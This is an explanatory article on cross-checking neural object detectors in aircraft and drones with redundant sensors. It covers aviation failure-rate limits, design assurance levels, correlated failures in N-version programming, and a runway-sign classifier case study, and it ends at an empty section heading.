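# Cross-checking machine-learning object detectors with redundant sensors in aircraft and drones

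## Why neural object detectors are hard to assure in aircraft

Aircraft and drones increasingly carry cameras and other sensors whose data a computer interprets in flight. The computer often uses an object detector, a program that lists the objects in the sensor data, such as a runway, a person on a landing pad or another aircraft. Most current detectors are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights). Engineers set the weights by training the network on labelled examples instead of writing rules. On camera images, neural networks can do far better than hand-written software, but they also make mistakes that nobody can predict from the design. This makes them hard to approve, because aviation's methods for approving software rely on such predictions.

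One way to guard against a neural object detector's errors is to compare its detections during flight with data from another source, such as a thermal camera, a map or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), and to act only on detections that the other source confirms. Whether this makes an aircraft safer depends on how the two sources fail and how rare failures must be to be acceptable in aviation.

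The assurance problem is concentrated in computer vision. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw) reviewed 70 articles on artificial intelligence in aerospace and plotted each application by the complexity of its method and the harm its failure could cause. Computer-vision applications clustered where both were high.

### What a detector reports, and how it errs

For each object it detects, a detector gives a location (usually a rectangle in the image, called a bounding box), a class such as "aircraft" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network produces many candidate boxes per image, most with low scores, and discards those that score below a threshold. The score is not necessarily the probability that a detection is correct, so detections that score 0.9 may be right more or less often than nine times in ten.

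To measure errors, testers run the detector on images in which people have marked the real objects, then check which reported boxes match the marked ones. They usually judge a match by intersection over union, the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. If a distant aircraft fills a box ten pixels square and the detector puts a box of the same size five pixels too far to the left, the boxes share 50 pixels and cover 150, so the overlap is one third. Under a common rule that requires at least one half, the testers record both a false detection and a missed detection, even though the detector roughly located the aircraft.

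A false detection is a reported object that is not there, or is not what the detector reports it to be. A missed detection is a real object that the detector does not report. Two ratios summarise them:

- precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false detections)
- recall = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + missed detections)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. The counts below are invented and assume a test set with 1,000 real aircraft.

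| Confidence threshold | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 960 | 240 | 40 | 960 ÷ 1,200 = 0.80 | 960 ÷ 1,000 = 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90 | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 720 | 30 | 280 | 720 ÷ 750 = 0.96 | 720 ÷ 1,000 = 0.72 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 removes 210 false detections but causes the detector to miss 240 more real aircraft. Changing the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other, whereas better training can reduce both.

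Precision, the share of detections that are correct, depends on how many real objects there are to find. In an empty sky, every detection is false, so the same detector's precision drops to zero. The number of false detections per hour is a more useful measure for flight. Averages also hide differences in performance between conditions. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), who worked on a network that spots other aircraft, argue in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that no single statistic gives a complete picture. They want separate limits on false and missed detections, both overall and for particular weather, lighting and distances. They may accept weak performance in a rare and harmless situation, but not when the other aircraft is very close.

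### Two ways to endanger a flight

A small cargo aircraft might use a camera to look for traffic and turn away without waiting for a pilot. Suppose a water droplet on the lens catches the sun, the detector reports an aircraft dead ahead, and the autopilot banks hard to the right. Most of the time this only wastes some fuel. On a parallel approach, with a real aircraft a short distance to the right, the manoeuvre creates the conflict it was supposed to prevent. False alarms are also a problem with a pilot on board, because a crew that has sat through twenty of them may ignore the next warning. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, lists both over-trust and under-trust by human operators among the difficulties that AI brings.

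Suppose a drone is inspecting a power line at a height of 40 metres when the arm of a construction crane crosses its path, thin and pale against a bright sky. The detector gives the arm a score of 0.55, below its threshold of 0.6, so the autopilot receives an empty list of detections, exactly as it would in open air. Unlike a false detection, this miss gives a person or another system nothing to question before the collision.

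A designer cannot make the aircraft safe by setting the detection threshold very low or very high. With a very low threshold, false alarms make the aircraft manoeuvre constantly, and with a very high one, it can hit obstacles that the detector missed.

### How aviation grades failures

Engineers judge how much either error matters by its effect on the aircraft. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the severity scale in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular's definition of a failure includes both the loss of a function and its malfunction. Each failure condition gets a severity class, and each class has a limit on the average probability per flight hour. The right-hand column below adds the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously a company must develop the function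 or item.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, order of magnitude | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
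| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement, and requires no calculation for minor conditions. Its rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

These limits are strict by machine-learning standards. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and makes one false detection in every 10,000 images, which would be a very good result on most published tests. It would still make 3.6 false detections an hour. Even if only one in a thousand of them led to a major failure condition, the rate would be 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour, or 360 times the limit. Designers can require an object to persist over several images before the aircraft reacts, which removes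 brief false detections but not those with a lasting cause, such as a droplet on the lens.

Testing cannot easily demonstrate very low failure rates. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, a standard statistical rule puts its true failure rate below about 3/*n* per hour with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour this way takes about 300,000 hours of flight without a failure, and showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion.

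Ordinary software would need the same impossible test programme, so aviation approves it differently. Software does not wear out at a measurable rate as a valve does, because its failures come from mistakes already in the program. The DAL therefore sets how much care goes into finding those mistakes, including how detailed the requirements are, how thorough the tests are and how independent the reviewers are. The level depends on how a system is used, not on its technology. Luettig and colleagues give the example of their own small neural network, which identifies the colour of a light-emitting diode (LED) from its electrical behaviour. The same design needs DAL D if it controls cabin lights and DAL A if it controls emergency lights. Likewise, a traffic detector that only prompts an attentive pilot could need a DAL several levels below that of a detector that steers an aircraft with nobody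 on board.

For drones, regulators mostly assess the operation rather than the machine. Under the European rules, the simplest flights need no prior approval, and the riskiest come under rules close to those for crewed aircraft. For flights in between, operators commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. It assigns a level from I to VI based on the risk to people on the ground and the risk of meeting crewed aircraft. The ground risk depends on who is below and on the drone's size and speed. Higher levels require stronger evidence for each safety measure, so the same drone and detector may need much more paperwork over a city than over a field.

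### Where ordinary software assurance breaks down

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a company writes down what the software must do and breaks this into smaller requirements until each one corresponds to particular lines of code. Every line of code must also trace back to a requirement. Tests then check each requirement, and a measure called structural coverage shows which parts of the code the tests have exercised. At DAL A, the tests must also show that each condition in each decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that no test reaches suggests that a test is missing or that the code should not be there.

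This procedure barely examines what a trained network has learned. The code that runs the network is short and generic, mostly loops that multiply and add. An engineer can trace, test and approve it and still learn almost nothing about whether the detector finds aircraft, because that ability is in the weights. A reviewer cannot trace a requirement such as "detect a light aircraft against cloud" to any particular weight or group of weights. Structural coverage is also of little use. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can produce 100% coverage.

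Gariel and colleagues assume a network whose weights stay fixed in flight and whose code is deterministic, so it always returns the same answer for the same image. Such a network is still hard to assure because testers can try only a tiny sample of the possible images, and it may give very different answers for two images that look nearly identical to a person. Testers therefore know its performance only as a statistic about the images they tried.

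Gariel and colleagues compare camera-based detection with radar, which aviation has certified for decades. A radar emits its own pulse, the physics of the echo is well understood, and the time the echo takes to return gives the distance. An engineer can model every step from the antenna to the detection and build the safety argument from those models. Nobody has an equivalent model of everything that sunlight, haze and terrain can do to a camera image, so the safety argument for a camera has to start from measurements of how well the finished system performs.

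Researchers have mathematically proved some properties of networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance algorithm, but Gariel and colleagues found two obstacles to using such methods on object detectors. The methods scale poorly to the large networks that process images, and many desirable properties, such as "performs well regardless of weather", are hard to state formally.

The remaining option is to state requirements as probabilities. In an example from Luettig and colleagues, a model must recognise an object with 98% probability. Testers can confirm that figure on their data, but the safety engineer then has to show that the remaining 2% does no harm and that the figure holds for images outside the test set. Predicting performance on unseen data remains an open research problem, as does turning such a prediction into a reliability figure that a conventional safety analysis could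 use.

### Learning assurance and the operational design domain

EASA extends the idea of careful development to the training process through what it calls learning assurance. This is a set of planned activities that give confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in "a data-driven learning process". The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise (work on new inputs) and be robust (keep working despite small disturbances).

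Much of the work concerns data. Developers have to document where each image came from, check the labels, and show that the collection represents the conditions of use. They also have to record how they produced each version of the model and show that moving it from the powerful computers used for training to the modest ones on board introduced no errors. Gariel and colleagues add that the images for the final test should come from separate flights, and ideally from an independent party. Two video images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can score well by memorizing the first.

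Engineers must define a detector's conditions of use before anyone can collect data for them. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as light, weather, height and place, under which a system is meant to work. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to the learned component itself and defines its ODD as a description of the inputs for which engineers design its behaviour. For a traffic detector, the ODD would include the time of day, the weather, the amount of traffic, the size and distance of other aircraft, and the properties of the camera.

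A detector's training data may not cover all the conditions that its operational design domain (ODD) allows. An ODD might allow any daylight flight with visibility above five kilometres, which includes a clear morning over fresh snow. If the training images contain no snow, the detector's measured performance is little guide to how well it will work that morning, even though the aircraft stays within its ODD. Luettig and colleagues note more generally that performance depends on the distribution of the data rather than the limits of the ODD, and that conditions can drift away from the data over time even when the developers made no mistake.

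### Checking the network in flight

Development cannot rule out every error, so designers add a runtime monitor, which checks during flight whether a model's inputs or outputs can be trusted and triggers a fallback if they can't. The fallback might be handing control to a pilot, climbing to a safe height or ignoring the detection.

The LED system shows why a monitor is necessary and where one can fail. When Luettig and colleagues connected an electric motor, or nothing at all, the classifying network named an LED colour every time, mostly with 100% confidence, so its confidence score was useless as a warning. They put an autoencoder in front of it, a second network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs only familiar inputs accurately, so a large reconstruction error means that the data differ from the training examples. This method detected the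 motors and the empty connections. It was less reliable for ageing, where it produced both false and missed detections, labelling 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged ones as new.

Both networks failed on a different type of green LED in the test data. Its electrical behaviour was much like that of a blue LED, so the classifier labelled it blue and the autoencoder raised no alarm. A cheap camera pointed at the diode would have revealed the mistake, which was undetectable from the electrical curve alone.

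This difficulty is the reason for a cross-check, which compares one detector's output with another source's during flight. If a camera-based detector reports an aircraft ahead, the cross-check looks for a report from the other source close enough in place and time to be the same object. A match supports the detection. If there is no match, the system may discard the detection, wait for more data or warn someone, depending on whether it would be worse to accept a false detection or reject a real one.

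Engineers who work with sensors often call this "cross-validation", which is confusing because in machine learning the term already means dividing a data set during development. A team might split its images into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until it has tested on each part once. Luettig and colleagues use the term more loosely for the 20% of their data that they set aside from training. In both machine-learning senses, cross-validation takes place before the flight and estimates how often a detector will be wrong, whereas a cross-check is meant to catch errors as they happen.

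### What counts as redundancy

A cross-check needs a second source, which designers can add at different levels of the system. They can duplicate the algorithm, for example by running two differently trained networks on the images from one camera. If one network mistakes a certain cloud shape for an aircraft, the other may not, but a droplet on the lens affects the images that both networks receive.

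A second camera of the same type compensates for a droplet on the first one's lens, a broken cable or a dead pixel. It does not help much when the sun is low, because glare affects both cameras.

The most fundamental way to make sensors differ is to change the sensing modality, the physical means by which a sensor observes (visible light, heat, laser ranging, radio or sound). A thermal camera does not need daylight, and LiDAR measures distance directly, whereas distance has to be inferred from a single camera image. But different modalities are only partly independent. Thick fog scatters laser light as well as sunlight, so a camera and a LiDAR unit can both fail in it while a radar keeps working.

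The FAA defines redundancy as the presence of more than one *independent* means of performing a function. Under its definition of a single failure, any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent counts as one. Two detectors that might both fail in fog therefore count as a single detector under the rule on catastrophic failures, until someone shows that their failures are independent.

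Proving independence matters because aircraft designers routinely combine parts with lower DALs, or a part and its monitor, into a function that meets a higher one. Luettig and colleagues doubt that this works for machine learning as it stands. They see no proof yet that two learned components stay independent, or that a system can reliably tell which of them has stopped performing. In their LED design, they tried to make the modules more independent by varying everything they could: separate measurements for each module, networks trained on different kinds of electrical curve, and two types of hardware. This deliberate difference between redundant parts, called dissimilarity, makes a shared failure less likely, but how much less likely has to be measured.

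## How agreement between detectors reduces false detections

Two detectors rarely make the same mistake at the same moment if their mistakes have separate causes. A cross-check removes false detections by relying on this, and basic probability shows how many it can remove.

Suppose a drone looks for other aircraft with a camera and a thermal camera, each with its own detector. In each frame (one image from each camera), each detector has a 0.001 probability of reporting an aircraft when none is present and a 0.95 probability of detecting one that is. At ten frames a second, one detector alone would make 36 false detections an hour on average in an empty sky.

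### Three rules for combining sources

Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. If the drone reacts only when both sources report an aircraft, the probability of a false detection falls to 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per frame, or about one every 28 hours. But the probability that both sources detect a real aircraft also falls, to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the drone misses it in almost 10% of frames instead of 5%.

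If the drone reacts to a report from either source, it misses an aircraft only when both sources miss it, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. However, it also reacts to false detections from either source, so the false detection rate almost doubles, from 0.001 to 1 − 0.999² = 0.001999.

With a third source of the same quality, the drone can react when at least two of the three agree. Three sources form three pairs, and each pair has a probability of *p*² of being wrong together, which adds up to 3*p*². If all three sources are wrong, all three pairs are wrong, so this sum counts that case three times. Subtracting the two extra counts gives 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The probability of a false detection is then about 0.000003. The same formula gives the probability of detecting a real aircraft as 3 × 0.95² − 2 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.993.

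| Rule | False detections per frame | False detections per hour | Real aircraft detected per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 0.001 | 36 | 0.95 |
| Both must agree | 0.000001 | 0.036 | 0.9025 |
| Either suffices | 0.001999 | 72 | 0.9975 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.000003 | 0.11 | 0.993 |

Requiring two of three sources to agree is the only rule here that reduces both false and missed detections compared with a single source, but the drone has to carry and power a third sensor.

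Requiring agreement greatly raises precision when real objects are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains an aircraft, and each source detects 95% of aircraft and reports a false detection in 0.1% of empty frames. Over a million frames, a single source makes 950 correct detections and 999 false ones, a precision of 49%. If both sources must agree and their errors are independent, about 902 correct detections and one false one remain, a precision of 99.9%.

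A designer can also require different levels of agreement for different actions. A drone might slow down when either source reports an aircraft but turn sharply only when both do, because slowing down unnecessarily is usually harmless, while an unnecessary sharp turn may not be.

### When two detections count as the same object

The figures above treat any two false detections in the same frame as agreement, even if they are at opposite corners of the view. In practice, a cross-check needs an association gate, which is the limit on difference in position and time within which two detections count as the same object. If the sources' false detections are independent and evenly scattered over the view, the expected number of chance matches per frame is

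false detections per frame from source 1 × false detections per frame from source 2 × (area of gate ÷ area of view)

Suppose the view is 1,000 pixels square. When both sources detect the same aircraft, the positions they give differ slightly because of errors in alignment, timing and box placement. Assume these differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, both horizontally and vertically. The gate is a square centred on the first source's detection, and its reach is the distance from the centre to each side.

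| Reach of gate (pixels) | Share of view | Real aircraft confirmed per frame | Chance matches per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16% | 42% | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.64% | 82% | 0.23 |
| 60 | 1.44% | 90% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 4% | 90% | 1.44 |

Doubling the gate's reach quadruples its area and therefore the number of chance matches. If the sources give positions in three dimensions, the number grows eightfold instead. Accepting detections from the previous and next frames as well triples the number of chance matches. Widening the gate beyond 60 pixels confirms hardly any more real aircraft.

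Chance matches are so rare in this example that the designer can use a wide gate. This changes if the designer lowers the detection thresholds to catch faint aircraft and each source then makes two false detections per frame. A gate with a reach of 40 pixels would then produce 2 × 2 × 0.0064 = 0.0256 chance matches per frame, or more than 900 an hour.

If the gate is too narrow, the drone's two sources may both detect the same aircraft but report positions that differ by more than the gate allows, and the cross-check then discards both detections.

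Misaligned sensors have the same effect. If a knock turns the thermal camera so that its detections shift 60 pixels to one side, a gate with a reach of 40 pixels confirms only 14% of real aircraft instead of 82%. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists such calibration faults among the cases where redundancy can fail, because each sensor still appears to work normally on its own. Software that freezes or delays images is another case, since it spoils the data before the detections are compared.

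### What correlation does to the figures

A gate removes coincidental false detections but not those that share a cause, because these tend to appear in the same place. If the sun glints off a wet roof, two detectors that use visible light may both report an aircraft there. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several redundant parts fail at once.

The correlation coefficient ρ measures how strongly two sources' errors go together. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If the sources have false-detection probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both are wrong in the same frame is

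P(both) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For the drone, the square root is 0.000999, almost a thousand times the independent figure of 0.000001, so even a small ρ accounts for most of the result.

| ρ | Joint false detections per frame | Joint false detections per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.036 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 3.6 |
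| 1 | 0.001 | 36 |

A correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in many fields, makes joint false detections a hundred times as frequent here as with independent errors. When the camera makes a false detection, the probability that the thermal camera does too is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. In the example with an aircraft in one frame in 1,000, precision drops from 99.9% to 90%.

The probability that two sources make a false detection together is at most the smaller of their individual probabilities, min(*p*₁, *p*₂). At that limit, requiring agreement removes none of the better source's false detections, and the drone still misses any real aircraft that the other source fails to detect. If the sources have different false-detection probabilities, this can happen at a correlation (ρ) well below 1. For example, if the probability were 0.01 for the thermal camera and 0.001 for the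 other camera, the thermal camera would repeat every one of the other camera's false detections at a ρ of only 0.31.

Correlated misses make a rule that accepts a detection from either source less reliable. With ρ = 0.1, the probability that both sources miss an aircraft rises from 0.0025 to 0.00725. The correlation slightly helps a rule that requires both sources to agree, because sources that tend to miss the same aircraft also tend to detect the same ones.

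Correlated errors remain a problem with three sources. If each pair has a correlation of 0.1, the false-detection rate for two-of-three agreement is between 0.0001 and 0.0003 per frame, depending on how often all three are wrong together. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give an example with three programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, a two-of-three vote fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

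### Separately written programs that failed together

Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical hardware failures are independent if the parts have separate housings and power supplies and good shielding. Design mistakes can't be assumed to be independent, because people who work separately can still make the same ones.

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural object detectors existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs every version on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority result. Airbus used a two-program form to control the slats and flaps of the A310. If the two programs' outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a delay, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to land safely.

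Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

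Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, slightly under 1%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In fact, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

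About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Several programmers forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Shared teaching could not explain the common faults, since those in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

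The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. In a 2026 replication described by Shape of Code, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used programs written by AI coding agents from five vendors. Joint failures again far exceeded the number expected if the programs failed independently: 426 instead of 6 in Pascal, 424 instead of 57 in Python, and 424 instead of 6 in Rust.

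*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs into every possible group of three with majority voting, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is not enough to justify approving a particular system.

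### Why some inputs are hard for every version

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already explained mathematically why separate development does not produce independent failures. For each input *x*, they define θ(*x*) as the proportion of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on *x*. Later authors call this the difficulty of the input. If two teams work without any contact, their programs both fail on a given input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

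P(one fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, and Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty between inputs. If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])². The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs then fail together more often than independent programs would, even if the teams have nothing in common.

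The same reasoning applies to detectors trained separately for the same task. Suppose the drone's two detectors make no false detections in 99% of frames, but each makes one with probability 0.1 in the remaining 1%, when the sun is low. Assume that their errors are independent within those low-sun frames. Each detector's average is still 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The probability that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, a hundred times what it would be if their errors were independent over the whole flight. One difficult condition that lasts for 1% of the flight is therefore enough to produce a correlation of about 0.1 between their errors.

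In an example where programs have an average failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, Eckhardt and Lee calculate that reducing the failure probability of a majority vote below 10⁻⁹ would take 17 programs, compared with five if the programs failed independently. Adding programs can even make a majority vote more likely to fail. If each of three detectors has a probability of 0.6 of making the same false detection in some rare condition, requiring two of the three to agree raises the probability of a false detection in that condition to 0.648.

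Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every input:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which is the mathematical case for making redundant parts dissimilar. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same idea to hardware whose failure probability varies with its operating environment, which is closer to a sensor's situation.

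Suppose a drone's camera has trouble with low sun and its thermal camera has trouble with hot rooftops, each in 1% of frames. If the two conditions never occur together, the detectors never make a joint false detection, which is better than independence. If the conditions overlap only by chance, the joint rate is 0.000001, the same as for independent detectors. But hot rooftops are common on sunny days, so the overlap may be greater. If half of the thermal camera's difficult frames are also difficult for the other camera, the joint rate is 0.00005, half the rate for two detectors that share all their difficult frames.

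Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and conclude that designers have to measure the dependence between versions. Preliminary results from neural networks support this. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) used views of three-dimensional digits from different directions as a stand-in for different sensors, and its results indicated that independence cannot be assumed even when networks receive different data. These results do not apply directly to physically different sensors such as cameras and radar.

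A second sensor needs to detect real aircraft reliably as well as differ from the first. If the thermal camera detected only 60% of real aircraft, requiring agreement would reduce the drone's detection probability to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, however different the two sensors were.

### Errors that last for many frames

Whatever misled a detector in one frame is probably still there in the next, so requiring a detection to persist over several frames filters out fewer false detections than it would if errors were independent between frames. With independent errors, a detector with a false-detection probability of 0.001 per frame would be wrong in three given frames in a row with probability 10⁻⁹.

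Suppose a false detection has a 90% chance of continuing into each following frame. The source is still wrong in one frame in 1,000, but its 36 false detections an hour now come in 3.6 episodes lasting ten frames on average. Requiring three frames in a row removes only 19% of the episodes. To remove 99.9% of them, the drone would have to require 67 frames in a row, which takes almost seven seconds. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 100 metres per second would cover more than 600 metres in that time.

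False detections can persist across frames even when two sources must agree. Suppose each source's false detection has a 0.9 probability of continuing into the next frame. Even if the sources err independently, a joint false detection continues with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so requiring detections to last three frames removes only about a third of the joint false detections.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, studied repeated detector errors in recordings from a car. A tracker links detections over time and estimates the probability that each tracked object exists. Standard trackers assume that detector errors are independent between frames. In one recording, a LiDAR-based detector repeatedly reported a vehicle where a bicycle, a signpost and some poles stood close together, with a confidence of only about 0.15 each time.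 In Motro and Ghosh's simplified calculation, which assumes independence, four such detections give the false vehicle a 99.8% probability of being real.

Missed detections can also persist from frame to frame. In another recording, the detector lost a distant car for three frames. If the tracker treated these misses as independent, its estimated probability that the car existed would drop from 99.9% to 11%. If the tracker allows for a real object being temporarily undetectable, the probability stays at 87.5%.

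Motro and Ghosh changed the tracker so that it also follows suspected false objects. They assumed that a false object rarely moves and tends to disappear when the car's viewing angle changes. They measured accuracy with a standard tracking score that penalizes false detections, missed detections and confusion between objects. A perfect score is 100. Following suspected false objects raised the score from 81.4 to 86.6 for a strong LiDAR detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 for a weaker one.

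In a test of two sensors, a camera alone scored 42.6. Adding sparse LiDAR data reduced the score to 33.4 when the tracker did not follow suspected false objects, because it often matched camera detections with LiDAR returns from objects that were not vehicles. When the tracker did follow suspected false objects, the combination scored 46.5. The same assumptions do not always hold for an aircraft. Its movement may expose a false detection caused by a building, but not one caused by a droplet on the lens, which moves with the camera.

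### How much testing is enough

To claim the full benefit of agreement, a designer has to show that joint errors are as rare as the calculation predicts. If the true probability of a joint error is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the rule from the previous section. To show with 95% confidence that the drone's joint false-detection rate is below 0.000001 per frame, testers need about three million independent frames without a joint error. A single joint error raises the 95% upper bound on *p* to about 4.7/*n*. For 99% confidence, testers need about 4.6 million independent frames without a joint error.

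If testers could assume that the two sources err independently, they would only need to show that each source's error rate is below 0.001, which takes about 3,000 error-free frames per source, and multiply the two results. Without that assumption, they need about a thousand times as much testing. Butler and Finelli point out that a two-of-three system fails at least as often as any two of its parts fail together. To show that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ without assuming independence, testers must therefore show that every pair's joint failure rate is below 10⁻⁹, which is as impractical as testing the whole system.

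A camera taking ten frames a second records three million frames in 83 hours, but successive frames are not independent trials. If the scene changed so little within each minute that all 600 frames gave the same result, each minute would count as one trial, and three million trials would take 50,000 hours.

The flights also have to include difficult conditions in realistic proportions. In the example with low sun in 1% of frames, testers who flew only around midday could record any number of frames without a joint false detection, even though the true rate over all flights is 0.0001. They can add flights at sunset, but then they need to know how common low sun is in normal use to calculate the overall rate. They may also overlook other difficult conditions.

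Comparing the detectors with each other on unlabelled video takes much less work, because nobody has to mark the real objects. Knight and Leveson criticise the equivalent shortcut in software testing, in which testers accept an output as correct if two programs agree on it. This method cannot find shared errors, because they look like correct results. People can find shared false detections by checking only the frames in which both detectors report an object. Objects that both detectors miss are harder to find, because someone has to search the remaining video or know from another source where the aircraft was.

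## Two different neural networks on one camera

The cheapest second source is another neural network that processes the same camera images, since it needs no extra sensor. It can only catch mistakes that the first network makes on its own, because a fault in the image reaches both networks. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center worked through this design for a hypothetical runway sign classifier to find out how far existing approval rules can cover a neural network. No standard for machine learning in aircraft existed at the time, and Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* describes the main candidate, ARP6983, as still in development in 2026.

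### From camera image to sign text

Airport signs with a red background give mandatory instructions, such as "no entry", and yellow ones give information, such as the way to a taxiway. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe three versions of a system that finds and reads these signs while an aircraft taxis. The simplest reads them aloud to the pilot, who can still see them, so a failure has only a minor effect and DAL D is enough. Another version, which needs DAL C, looks for signs such as "do not enter", warns the crew and brakes if they do not react. The most demanding version, which needs DAL B or A, helps steer an aircraft that taxis by itself.

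All three use the same processing chain. A forward-facing camera takes at least ten images a second, and software shrinks each one to 128 × 128 pixels. The YOLOv2 neural network returns a bounding box and a class ("mandatory" or "information") for each sign. The software crops the image to the box, and an ordinary text-recognition program reads the lettering. The system has to recognise signs less than 75 metres away, and at least 95% of its detections and readings must be correct. Dmitriev and colleagues chose these figures arbitrarily because they were not designing for a particular aircraft.

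### The case for DAL D

At DAL D, DO-178C mainly requires a developer to write down what the software must do and test that it does so. The developer does not have to provide the detailed requirements and structural coverage that make neural networks hard to approve. Dmitriev and colleagues treated the training images as part of the written requirements, because the images determine what the network learns. Reviewers checked the images along with the other requirements, and confirmed that every requirement had at least one test image. On this basis, the study argues that a developer can meet all the DAL D objectives.

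The team found no public collection of airport sign images, so they generated 500 with the FlightGear flight simulator. They used 275 for training, 75 for tuning and 150 for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. Schumann, in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, says 20% of the test images were real, which implies about 250 test images in all.

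The network achieved an "average precision" above 99% on the combined test set. However, the study calculates this figure as correct detections divided by the number of real signs, which is recall, so it leaves out false detections. Separate robustness tests did include non-sign objects with text on them, for which the correct output was an empty list. They also included signs in poor light, but a missed sign in those conditions counted as a pass.

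Even a perfect score on 250 independent images would only show, with 95% confidence, that the network misses fewer than about 1.2% of signs. These images were also not a fully independent test, because when the network did worse on them than on the tuning images, the team looked at its failures, added training images, corrected bounding boxes and retrained it until it passed. The team presents the real-image test as a demonstration of the method, not as full-scale testing.

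### How two DAL D networks can serve a DAL C function

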